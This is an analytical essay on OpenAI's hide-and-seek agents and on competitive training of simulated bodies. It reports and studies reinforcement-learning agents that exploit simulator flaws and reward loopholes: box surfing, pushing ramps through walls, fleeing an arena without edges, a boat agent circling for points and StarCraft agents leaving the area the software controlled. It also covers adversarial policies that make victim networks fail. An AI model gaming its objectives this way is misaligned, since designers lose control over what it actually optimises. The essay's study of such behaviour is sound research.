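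The shelter construction result is the most informative because this test most resembles fort building. Hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek gave the agent no advantage there over a network with random weights. In both building tests, agents from phase 1, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later phases.

Baker and colleagues think the skills are entangled, meaning the network does not store "enclose something with boxes" separately from the rest of its play. A hider decides where to put a box partly from its own position, its teammates and the time left, and it has only ever needed to enclose itself. On this view, the three modest gains come from reusing the network's representations of objects and rooms rather than whole skills. The gains may also be modest partly because the retraining method fails to bring out a skill the network has.

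Agents from phase 6 scored 20 per cent higher than agents from phase 1 on lock and return, which tests memory for places. But the ability to keep track of hidden boxes was strong in phase 1 and then disappeared, so later phases did not simply add to the abilities of earlier ones. Keeping track of hidden boxes may be more useful while agents chase one another around walls than once the hiders sit in a locked fort, though the experiment does not test this.

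The agents were more flexible within the game. They had trained with at most three hiders and two ramps, and the hiders' reward declined only gradually when the researchers added more of either without further training. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to enable them to handle situations they have never experienced, as humans and higher animals can. The test results look much more like adaptation to one niche.

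### Was any of it new?

Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, doubted that the experiment added much. Self-play had already produced unexpected strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and he told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods here." Igor Mordatch, one of the hide-and-seek researchers, replied that the agents could develop further and that they had taught themselves to make their own tools, not just to win.

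Jaśkowski is right about the methods, since the paper itself describes its algorithms as standard and OpenAI had used the same training system for Dota 2. Mordatch's reply goes too far, because the agents moved and locked boxes and ramps that the designers had supplied and never made new ones. The experiment's contribution is a sequence of strategies that people can follow. A strategy in Dota 2 is hard to separate from the hundreds of items and abilities that its designers built in, whereas in hide-and-seek anyone can see which problem a locked ramp solves and which team created that problem.

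## Were box surfing and the other physics exploits bugs or discoveries?

Two of the six phases in that sequence depend on box surfing, which would be impossible with a real box. A seeker stands on a box, grabs it and moves it across the floor, though it has nothing to push against except the box itself.

### How surfing works

The simulator moves an agent by applying a horizontal force directly to its body. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, this force acts whether or not the agent is on the ground. A separate grab action rigidly attaches an agent to the nearest box for as long as the agent holds on. The rules required the box to be in front of the agent, but a box underfoot evidently counted.

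Let the agent have mass $m$ and the box mass $M$. The movement force is $F$, the friction coefficient between box and floor is $\mu$, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. When an agent grabs the box it is standing on, the two move as one body, and once they are sliding their acceleration $a$ follows from

$$(m+M)\,a = F - \mu (m+M)\,g.$$

If $F$ is larger than the friction, the box speeds up with the agent on top.

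The agent's movement force breaks Newton's third law, under which every force on one body comes with an equal and opposite force on another. A person standing on a real crate has to push it backwards to push themselves forwards. If they are also holding on to the crate, the two forces cancel, so the term $F$ disappears from the equation and the crate stays where it is.

Each design choice looks reasonable by itself. On the floor, applying a force to the body is a simple substitute for legs, since a walker's feet would push against a floor that doesn't move. The agents also need to grab boxes to drag them. The two choices cause a problem only when an agent holds the object it is standing on.

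Moving agents by applying an equal and opposite force to whatever they stand on would have prevented surfing. An agent could no longer drive a box from on top of it, but a ramp wedged against a fort could absorb the force, so seekers could still run up it. The most obvious rule, applying the force only to agents touching the floor, would stop seekers from running up ramps and probably eliminate the ramp-use phase too. The simplest fix would be to release the grab whenever an agent stands on the object it is holding. Even then, a seeker on the floor might drag a box with a teammate riding on it, which would also work with real boxes.

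Baker and colleagues' explanation of surfing points to the agents' movement action. OpenAI had decided where the force from that action would act, and the simulator, MuJoCo, correctly calculated the resulting motion. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, nevertheless calls surfing a bug in the physics simulator. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) comes closer with "an unintended feature of the game world". The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a more accurate simulator would have reproduced surfing just as well.

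### Running away, and other tricks with ramps

In early versions, the arena had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders used their head start to pick up a wall, then ran backwards indefinitely while holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won this way. OpenAI's video caption, reproduced by Packt Hub, mentions a box instead of a wall and says hiders learned this only "in rare cases". The two accounts are probably compatible, because some of the boxes are long enough to be mistaken for walls, and hiders could win every game with the strategy once they learned it, even if they rarely did.

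The researchers stopped hiders from running away by adding walls around the play area and a penalty for going too far outside it. The penalty was probably more than the backup that Dharna and colleagues suppose it was, because Baker and colleagues included outer walls in only some episodes. In the others, only the penalty discouraged hiders from leaving.

After the repair, hiders still carried boxes as shields in two of the less varied training set-ups, both with a single hider and no walls. They now did this inside the permitted area.

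Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI, as quoted by Dharna and colleagues, explained that the hiders were abusing MuJoCo's contact physics. A simulator of this kind advances in small time steps and pushes objects apart after they begin to overlap. A hard shove into a corner can probably force a ramp so far into the wall that this correction pushes it out the far side.

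In the simpler arena with a single room, both teams lose reward if they take an object outside, which would discourage hiders from throwing ramps out. Baker and colleagues do not say that this exploit was the reason for the rule, but hiders in that arena cannot lock ramps, so throwing one out would have been especially useful to them.

In a post that The Sociable reproduces, OpenAI reported that seekers could also launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This would get a seeker over a wall with less careful positioning than ordinary ramp use, but OpenAI's description doesn't include a cause or a fix.

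### The trap that nobody expected

A variant in which the seekers collect food and the hiders try to protect it produced another surprise. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets over the middle of an arena with three hiders, two seekers and seven long boxes. Each pellet a seeker collected gave every seeker 3 points and took 3 from every hider. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 of 200 steps, and they had to stand still for the last 60 while the seekers could keep collecting.

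The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap, leaving its teammates a way out. The hiders used two long boxes to secure the trap.

This needs no peculiarity of the simulator. Someone who could move furniture and immobilised opponents in a real room could do the same.

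### Broken physics, broken expectations or a broken game

The word "exploit" covers behaviours that break the physics the designers intended, behaviours that are physically sound but unforeseen, and behaviours that defeat the purpose of the game.

| Behaviour | What made it possible | What was done about it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | a movement force that pushes back on nothing | hiders learned to lock the boxes | breaks the intended physics |
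| Pushing ramps through the wall | errors in handling contact | a penalty for removing objects, in the one-room arena | breaks the intended physics |
| Launching off a ramp | probably errors in handling contact | no repair described | breaks the intended physics, tentatively |
| Trapping the seekers | hiders can push seekers who cannot move | changes to a penalty, which did not stop it | sound but unforeseen |
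| Running away behind a box | an arena without an edge | walls and a penalty | defeats the purpose |

Surfing is a doubtful case because the simulator calculated it correctly. It would be realistic if the agents had propellers on their backs, since a propeller pushes against the air and works as well on top of a box as on the floor. Whether surfing breaks the intended physics therefore depends on what kind of body the sphere represents. Baker and colleagues describe agents that run, chase and jump, and OpenAI's videos show them as small figures. A running body has to push against what is under it, so surfing belongs with the broken physics.

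The ramp launch is harder to place. Real ramps also turn forward motion into upward motion, and a body that coasts up one at speed $v$ can rise by at most

$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g},$$

or about 46 centimetres at 3 metres per second. A higher jump would need energy from somewhere else, either from the agent's continued push or from the simulator's correction of an overlap. Measurements of the speed and height would help to settle it. For now, the best reason for the classification is that OpenAI presented the launch as an example of agents using tools to "break our simulated physics".

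Hiders who use their head start to run away behind a box on an endless plane break no physical law, but they leave the seekers with no game to play. Dharna and colleagues use a different scheme that separates gaming the objective from exploiting a weakness in the environment. They say this case could fit either group, but they class it as an environmental weakness because the researchers changed the environment as well as the reward.

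The label therefore depends on how the designers fix the problem. The same collection includes StarCraft II agents that learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them, so that the game's own, fairly competent program took over and fought for them. The designers changed the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues count the case as an environmental exploit. They write that if the designers had penalised the agents instead, the same behaviour would have counted as reward hacking.

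The trap for the seekers also nearly defeats the purpose of its game, since a walled-in seeker collects no food and the large fort never appeared. Baker and colleagues still welcomed it as a sign that many different rules can lead to complex behaviour. One reason to agree is that the hiders still had to coordinate and build, while the fleeing hiders only had to keep running.

### Four phases or six?

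One argument for calling surfing a discovery is that it was hard to find. Nobody at OpenAI had thought of it, and it took longer to emerge than any other strategy. A sceptic could say that in the first four phases the agents only recovered the designers' own ideas, since designers put boxes and ramps in an arena because they look useful. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers see unexpected behaviour like surfing as proof that their system can discover tasks beyond those they had in mind. Benson suggests that agents able to exploit flaws might also find solutions that people would not have considered.

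Surfing can also be read as an artefact of the simulation. Baker and colleagues list it in their discussion section among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid, though they also count it as the fifth phase. A wheeled robot that had learned to surf would climb onto a box, grab it and stay in place. The sixth phase, in which the hiders lock the spare boxes, would not carry over either, because locking them is useful only if the seekers can surf.

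Without surfing, four phases remain. They should still appear under a stricter movement rule, because in each of them the agents push off from the floor or a ramp, and either can take the force. Baker and colleagues also found four phases when they added food as a second reward for the hiders.

Correcting the simulator would not necessarily end the progression at four stages. Seekers who could not surf would still be losing to hiders who locked the ramps and sealed themselves in forts, and they might eventually find another strategy, such as towing a teammate on a box. Retraining the agents without the ability to grab a box they are standing on would test this.

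Whether to count all six phases or only the first four depends on the claim. All six are evidence for the hypothesis that learners set one another new problems, since the hiders had to respond to box surfing whether or not it was realistic. Similarly, nobody discounts a chess program's discoveries just because chess pieces move unrealistically. But Baker and colleagues also claim that competition can lead to "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior", and only the first four phases should count as evidence for that.

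### Why competition keeps finding flaws

Agents also exploit flaws when they train alone. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a boat-racing agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, scoring on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. It had little reason to explore further because the targets kept giving the same reward.

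In hide-and-seek, a flaw becomes less useful to one team as the other learns to counter it. Once the hiders lock the boxes, surfing earns the seekers less reward, and they may exploit another flaw next.

By the time the hiders were locking the ramps away, they had blocked the attacks that the designers had foreseen. Any attack that still worked had to be one the designers had missed, and some of those were bound to depend on flaws.

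A team can counter an opponent's exploit only if the rules give it a way to do so. The hiders could stop box surfing because they had a preparation period in which to lock the boxes. The seekers had no comparable way to stop a hider from running away forever, so the researchers had to intervene. Box surfing extended the sequence of strategies and counterstrategies, but running away could have ended it if the researchers had left the arena without a boundary.

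Baker told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that unexpected behaviour could become a safety problem in more complex environments but might also help solve problems, according to Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*.

Changing the reward may not remove an exploit that still yields enough reward. In the food game, Baker and colleagues tried several versions of a penalty for hiders who came too close to the outer wall, where they built the trap. Without the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers after 35 billion samples of experience. With a penalty that began after the preparation period, they needed 70 billion. When the penalty applied throughout the game, they needed 140 billion, and they learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers into the corner with a long box.

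## Does what the agents did count as tool use?

A hider that pushes a seeker into a corner with a long box is using a tool by almost any standard. The other behaviours are less clear. Baker and colleagues call fort building the hiders' first tool use, but they never define the term. Biologists have argued about its definition for decades, because they have to decide whether a nest, or a branch that an ape hides behind, belongs in the same category as a hammer. In work on language models, "tool use" usually means calling software, such as a search engine or a calculator.

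### Three definitions

Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition of tool use was the standard for a long time, and St. Amant and Horton (2007) start from it in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*. Under Beck's definition, an animal uses a tool when it takes a loose object from its surroundings and, with its help, more easily changes the "form, position, or condition" of some other object, of another animal or of itself. The animal must have the tool in its grip while using it or shortly beforehand, and must be responsible for turning it the right way.

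The computer scientists St. Amant and Horton proposed to replace this definition with "the exertion of control over a freely manipulable external object". The goal must be either to alter the physical properties of a target "via a dynamic mechanical interaction" or to mediate "the flow of information" between the user and its surroundings or other organisms. A gorilla that tests the depth of a pond with a stick is using a tool in the second sense, because it learns about its surroundings even though it changes nothing that matters to it.

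Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck revised Beck's definition in 2011, and Dani and Ramsey call the revision the main point of reference today in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (2025). It allows the tool to be an "unattached or manipulable attached" object and requires that the user "holds and directly manipulates the tool during or prior to use". The list of targets is unchanged, and the user is still responsible for orienting the tool. In *On animals and tools* (2012), St. Amant accepts that this definition supersedes his own.

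All three definitions exclude fixed surfaces. Breaking an egg with a handheld rock is tool use, but cracking it on a fixed rock is not, even if the forces are the same. The definitions differ over objects that are attached but movable. St. Amant and Horton imagine a bird that swings a hook on an anchored string to catch the handle of a bucket. Beck's definition excludes this because the string is attached. St. Amant and Horton's includes it because the bird can move the hook freely, and the 2011 revision would too.

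They also differ over construction. Biologists generally don't count nest building as tool use, and the 2011 revision has a separate category for constructions. Dani and Ramsey report that a construction consists of two or more linked objects that form something functional and fairly permanent, which nobody holds or manipulates as a whole once it is finished. They object that this puts hunting with a rifle in the same category as nest building, while hunting with a spear remains tool use.

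A chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach fruit is a harder case. Beck counted this as tool use because carrying a single box and climbing on it would fit his definition, and it seemed inconsistent to exclude a more sophisticated version. St. Amant and Horton exclude it, arguing that stacking produces a static arrangement and that climbing is a separate action. If the chimpanzee took a long break between the two, Beck's definition would no longer apply, although the break makes no important difference.

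The last disagreement is about control. For Beck, a user either is or is not responsible for the tool, whereas St. Amant and Horton treat control as a matter of degree. A monkey that happens to discourage a pursuer by knocking branches loose as it flees has almost no control, while a chimpanzee that hammers a nut has a great deal.

### The verdicts

Applying these definitions to simulated agents takes some interpretation. "Organism" has to include agents, and an agent's "goal" has to mean the result for which training reinforced the behaviour. Biologists face a similar difficulty, since it is unclear whether a wasp that flattens earth with a pebble has goals.

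A seeker that drags a ramp to a fort and runs up it does much the same as Beck's chimpanzee with a single box. The seeker holds the ramp just before using it, turns it the right way and changes its own position. St. Amant and Horton would say the seeker has made a static arrangement and then climbed it.

A fort is a construction under the 2011 definition, although a single box in a doorway is harder to classify. One could argue that a fort also alters the hiders' "condition", in Beck's sense, from visible to hidden. St. Amant and Horton warn against reading the word so broadly, since a chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat would also have changed its condition. They count an orangutan that hides behind a detached branch, but only on the assumption that it holds the branch. Hiders let go of their boxes, so forts may not fall under St. Amant and Horton's own clause about information, even though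 they block the seekers' view.

Locking a ramp is not tool use under any definition. Tool use involves a user, a tool and a target, and a hider that drags a ramp away or locks it acts on the ramp directly, with no tool in between, much as someone who hides a neighbour's ladder is not using it. Locking the spare boxes in the sixth phase is not tool use for the same reason.

Riding a box passes all three tests. The seeker holds the box throughout, steers it, changes its own position and gains a view over the walls. The locked ramp it climbs to get onto the box is not a tool, because the seeker cannot move it.

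| Behaviour | Beck | Shumaker, Walkup and Beck | St. Amant and Horton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a ramp to a fort and climbing it | yes | yes | no |
| Building a fort | doubtful | no (construction) | probably not |
| Locking a ramp out of the way | no | no | no |
| Riding a box | yes | yes | yes |
| Running behind a carried box | probably | yes | yes |
| Pushing a seeker with a long box | yes | yes | yes |

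In the main experiment, the seekers used tools, while the hiders mostly built things and put things out of reach. Surfing is the only behaviour in the six phases that meets every definition, and it depends on a movement force that no real body could produce. The long box is better evidence of tool use, but it comes from the food game, not the main experiment.

The label "tool use" is also a poor measure of skill. Hiders that carried a box as a shield while running away count as tool users more clearly than hiders that built forts, but *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes carrying the box as the less sophisticated strategy.

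Roboticists use a broader definition. *Robot tool use* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2023) starts from the 2011 version but allows static interactions and any goal, because robots have to work with tools that people designed for many purposes. Ramp use clearly qualifies under this definition, and forts may too.

### What "emergent" means here

Baker and colleagues call the tool use emergent because no reward was based on objects and nobody demonstrated how to use them. This differs from earlier work in which researchers trained robots or simulated agents on tasks that required tools. The researchers expected the agents to build forts, so "emergent" does not mean that the behaviour was unforeseen, nor does it mean that the agents started with nothing.

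Qin and colleagues divide robot tool use into perception, manipulation and high-level cognition, which helps separate what the agents were given from what they learned. The simulator did most of the perception. A robot with a camera has to locate a screw precisely before it can use a screwdriver. The hide-and-seek agents received object positions directly as numbers, along with box sizes and readings from 30 distance sensors. The network also processed boxes and ramps through separate input layers, so it never had to learn to tell them apart.

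Part of the manipulation was also built into the environment. A robot must choose where to grip a tool and how hard, but an agent using the grab action chooses neither. An agent can also lock an object in place with a single action, where a person would need bolts or a heavy weight. The designers also chose the heights of the boxes and ramps, and those heights made the ramps useful.

The agents could grab objects from the start, but they had to learn how to use them. A ramp helps only if it touches the right wall and faces the right way, just as a screwdriver has to fit the slot. Seekers had to learn to fetch the ramp, place it and then climb it. Hiders learned to divide the work, often bringing one box each to the building site. The agents trained for a long time before the first forts appeared, which shows that the grab action alone was not enough to produce these skills.

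The arenas also influenced what emerged. The lone hiders that got no further than running away behind a box had no walls in their arenas, while lone hiders with random walls went through all six phases. This is probably because existing walls can serve as sides of a fort, so a hider needs fewer boxes and an early, clumsy attempt is more likely to succeed. Competition gave the agents a reason to find uses for the objects, but the designers had determined which uses they could realistically find.

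### Using a tool without understanding it

The biologists deliberately defined tool use with little reference to the user's mind. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck set out their definition in *Animal Tool Behavior*, which sorts cases into 22 modes, such as throwing and pounding, and leaves cognition aside, as *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* points out. An agent can therefore meet a definition without any understanding of why the tool works.

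The same is true of animals. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment with woodpecker finches, some of which use tools to get food while others do not. Researchers gave both groups, and a related species that never uses tools, four problems that tested physical reasoning and general learning. The tool users did no better on the physical problems and did better on only one test of general learning, although the researchers had expected them to learn faster.

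New Caledonian crows are a more impressive case, since they make several kinds of tool in the wild. St. Amant and Horton mention experiments in which a crow finds or makes a hook and uses it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. But Bluff, Weir and colleagues (2007), in *Tool-related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows*, caution that the complexity of a behaviour doesn't indicate how complex the thinking behind it is. Many animals build elaborate nests, and nobody supposes this takes exceptional intelligence. A crow's hook is better evidence of understanding if the crow has never made anything like it before.

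Researchers therefore change the problem after the animal has solved it. In the trap-tube task, food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a pit in its floor, and the animal has to push the food out with a stick without dropping it into the pit. Once the animal succeeds reliably, the experimenters turn the tube over so that the pit is on top and can no longer catch the food. An animal that still steers the food away from the pit may have learned a rule about which end to push from. But the result is hard to interpret, because the old method still gets the food out, and an animal that understands the pit might keep using it. Other tests offer unfamiliar tools, only some of which can work, such as a rigid stick and a floppy one.

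*Reasoning and Generalization in RL* uses the trap tube as a model for testing reinforcement learning agents, with separate test sets for different kinds of generalisation. A similar test for hide-and-seek would freeze the network and remove the ramps. Seekers cannot get onto a box without a ramp, so loose boxes would be harmless. A lone hider with nine boxes should lock only the ones in its fort. If it still tries to lock all nine, it has probably learned a habit of locking boxes rather than anything about what makes them dangerous. Unlike avoiding the upturned pit, this habit would put the hider at a disadvantage, because it would take up time needed for building.

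The hiders would have to be able to see that there were no ramps. They would also need training with varying numbers of ramps, but never with none. Otherwise, a failure might only show that the network behaves erratically when its input looks unfamiliar.

A test with an unfamiliar tool would be harder to arrange. Each type of object has its own input layer, so the network cannot take in a staircase, for example. Baker and colleagues had to add a new, untrained layer for the test with marked building sites. Their five tests outside the game don't settle the question, because the agents could train further on each task. Hide-and-seek training gave small gains at best in those tests. Mordatch told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way.

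### Fitting a niche or solving a new problem

Toussaint asks whether such work imitates evolution fitting an agent to a niche or an animal solving a problem it has never met. The biologist John Alcock drew a similar distinction between stereotyped and flexible tool use. Qin and colleagues explain that antlions throw sand at their prey in much the same way every time. The behaviour is inherited and developed from the sand-flicking that maintains their pits. Chimpanzees that fish for termites learn the skill individually and adjust it to the situation.

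The hide-and-seek agents don't fit neatly into either group. They adjust to a new layout in every game, which is more than an antlion does. But their network's weights are fixed once training ends, so an agent can adapt to something new only by using its memory of the current game. If training corresponds to evolution and a single game to a life, ramp use is closer to an instinct, though a versatile one. Baker made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine, saying that a side that learns a skill has in effect acquired a beneficial mutation, but he also said that the experiment was not evolution.

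Toussaint's two options may be compatible. Bluff and colleagues report that young New Caledonian crows begin to use tools without having watched others do it. An inherited tendency may therefore be the basis for flexible use later. Hide-and-seek could in principle play a similar role for artificial agents by giving them skills that they then apply to new problems.

Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum's Virtual Tools game tests the kind of problem solving that Toussaint had in mind. The player chooses one of a few objects and places it in a two-dimensional scene to set off a chain of collisions that, for example, knocks a ball into a goal. Each puzzle is new, and the aim is to solve it in a few attempts. The researchers' program starts with human-designed assumptions about where a tool is likely to be useful and simulates placements before acting.

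Allen and her colleagues thus told their program to use tools and built in much of what it needed to do so quickly. OpenAI's agents had neither advantage, but they needed about 100 million games to learn to use a ramp. To show the kind of problem solving Toussaint described, they would have to cope with an unfamiliar obstacle or object within a single game, without further training. They did cope with extra ramps and teammates, but ramps and teammates were already familiar to them.

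## Can competition teach simulated bodies to move?

The hide-and-seek agents were spheres, so they never had to learn to walk. A body with legs must coordinate many joints at once or it falls over. A beginner that cannot stay on its feet loses nearly every contest, so it learns little from its losses. Researchers who train such bodies through competition therefore usually add other help, such as rewards for standing up or skills learned beforehand. This makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the opponent.

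### Creatures that fight over a cube

Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) used competition to evolve simulated bodies as well as their movements. Each creature's genes described blocks, the joints between them, and small control circuits inside the blocks that turned sensor readings into forces on the joints. Copying the gene for a limb also copied its circuits, so a mutation could add a second arm that already worked.

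Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If they finished at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the cube, the first creature's score was

$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}.$$

A creature one metre from the cube whose opponent was three metres from it scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by keeping its opponent away from the cube as well as by getting close to it. Taller creatures had to start further back because otherwise they could win by falling onto the cube.

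Populations typically had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived to produce the next generation. Sims had to decide who should play whom. If all 300 creatures play one another, each generation needs 44,850 contests. Random pairs need only 150, but then a creature's score depends heavily on which opponent it draws. A knockout tournament needs 299, and its results still depend a lot on the early draws. Sims judged the results most interesting when every creature played the previous generation's champion, which also takes 299 contests. He usually kept two separate species, and creatures competed only against members of the other species.

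Some creatures crawled to the cube like inchworms, some rolled, and a few walked. Once both species could reach it, they evolved ways to counter each other. Some pushed the opponent away, some covered the cube with their bodies, and others knocked it aside and followed it. A small change to the original strategy sometimes defeated the counter-strategy, and in some runs the lead changed many times. In others, one species found a good strategy early and its rival never evolved a way to beat it.

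Sims also bred creatures to swim and walk without opponents, so competition was not necessary for locomotion. The distance score helped too, because it gave a creature credit for getting part of the way. Competition added pushing, covering and snatching, but most creatures made the same movements whatever their opponent did, and only a few could follow the cube when it moved.

### Two bodies, four games

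In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI kept the design of the bodies fixed and trained neural networks to control them. The bodies were a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints and a humanoid with seventeen. Igor Mordatch, a member of the group, later worked on hide-and-seek.

In *Run to Goal*, two agents face each other and each tries to reach the far side first. *You Shall Not Pass* has the same layout, but one agent only has to block the other and stay on its feet. In *Sumo*, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a ring. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out. An agent gains 1,000 points for a win and loses 1,000 for a defeat.

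An untrained humanoid has almost no chance of scoring a penalty by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a second reward for basic movement, which they gradually removed. If $s_t$ is the movement reward at step $t$, and $R$ is the result of the game when it ends at step $T$, the agent receives

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The weight $\alpha_t$ falls in a straight line to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. In *Sumo*, for instance, $s_t$ rewards an agent for standing and for staying near the centre of the ring.

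The agents then learned behaviors beyond those the movement rewards encouraged. A humanoid blocker raised its arm, and the runner learned to duck under it. Sumo wrestlers took up a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. Kickers moved quickly left and right before shooting, apparently to deceive the goalkeeper.

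The researchers also trained agents that kept the movement reward throughout. The wrestlers learned to stand and move to the centre, the goalkeepers stood up but did not defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents whose movement reward had faded out clearly beat them. The movement reward was essential at the start but harmful later, and it cannot account for the ducking or the feints. Both groups trained against learning opponents, so the comparison can't show whether a good fixed opponent would have worked as well. The researchers also gave the goalkeeper two bonuses throughout training, one for touching the ball and one for still standing at the end, because they made its defending look more realistic.

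### How old should the opponents be?

When each agent trained only against its opponent's latest version, one side often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked opponents at random from saved versions, and used *Sumo* to test how old those versions should be allowed to be. The figures below show the average share of games that agents trained with each setting won against agents trained with the other three.

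| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| the latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| the most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| the most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| the whole of training | 35% | 50% |

The best setting depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring because it is hard to topple, while an untrained humanoid falls within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it. Leagues and other more general schemes for choosing opponents build on the same idea.

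### A wrestler in the wind

To test whether the skills were useful outside the game, the researchers exposed a sumo humanoid to gusts of wind, which it had never encountered in training. They compared it with a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. Each had 50 steps without wind to steady itself, then faced a gust every 50 steps. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker lasted 179. When the gusts were three times as strong, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95.

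The wrestler clearly had better balance, but the comparison favours it because the walker had learned to move forwards without ever being pushed. A fairer comparison would use a humanoid trained alone to withstand random shoves, which would separate the effect of an adapting opponent from the effect of being pushed.

### Opponents that barely play

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked the networks that Bansal and colleagues had released. They froze one network, the "victim", and trained a new opponent, the "adversary", against it using ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victim.

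In *You Shall Not Pass*, the normal blocker stopped the victim in 47 per cent of games. The adversary stopped it in 86 per cent without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay contorted, and the victim fell over without being touched. In *Kick and Defend*, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground.

*Sumo* rules out this trick, since an adversary that falls loses. The adversary learned instead to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. Against the other two, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that a wrestler could lose by falling before its opponent touched it. Bansal and colleagues had counted such falls as draws.

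Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games in *Sumo* and *You Shall Not Pass*, but 30 to 50 per cent in *Kick and Defend*. In the first two games, at least, the adversary had therefore found particular positions that made the victim's network fail, rather than winning just because it behaved strangely.

In the most telling test, the researchers hid the adversary by replacing the victim's readings of its opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start. The blinded victim did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78 per cent of games, but it beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time. It could still run to the line, so the fault lay in how its network used information about its opponent, a skill that competitive training should have made robust.

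This also limits what we can conclude from the wind test. The wrestler received zeros in place of its readings of an opponent, so the test measured its balance when it was effectively alone. An agent can have good general balance and still respond sensibly only to the kinds of opponent it has met. Self-play provided many opponents, but they all came from the same process and all tried to play properly.

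Training the victim further against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, though a victim that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. New adversaries beat the retrained victims at least as often as before. But they had to trip the victims physically, so the retraining may have removed the original weakness. Attacks have become stronger. In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), an adversary that also learned to imitate its opponent won 90 per cent of games of *Kick and Defend*.

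Ants were much harder to attack than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the number of readings an adversary can manipulate, which is 15 for an ant's joints and 24 for a humanoid's. Stability is another plausible explanation, since a four-legged body may stay upright even when it responds badly to its opponent. The experiment changed both factors at once, so testing a humanoid that saw fewer of its opponent's joints would help to separate them.

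### Football with real robots

A fall does more harm to a real robot than to a simulated one. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained one-on-one football players in simulation, then put the finished policy on humanoid robots without further training. The robots were 51 centimetres tall and had 20 joints.

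The DeepMind team trained two separate skills before any real competition began. One was getting up, for which the robot practised reaching poses taken from the manufacturer's own routine. The other was scoring, against an untrained opponent that fell over almost at once and stayed down. Then a single network learned to play the full game against earlier copies of itself, while training held it close to the two skills. In each state, this stage maximised

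$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[Q] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{skill}}),$$

where $Q$ is the predicted future reward and the second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ departs from the relevant skill: getting up for a robot on the ground, scoring for one on its feet. While the predicted reward was below a set level, $\lambda$ rose towards 1 and the network mostly copied the skill. Above that level, $\lambda$ fell to 0 and the network was free to improve on it.

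On the real robots, the policy did much better than the scripted movements, even after the team tuned the scripts for walking and turning.

| | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with run-up | – | 2.77 m/s |

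These gains come from comparing learning to scripts, so they do not measure the value of competition. Other experiments by the team come closer to measuring that, and in them competition did not teach the bodies to walk. Without the two skills, agents rewarded only for goals learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the researchers added rewards for walking and a penalty for lying down, but still left out the two skills, the agents learned to get up and stand still.

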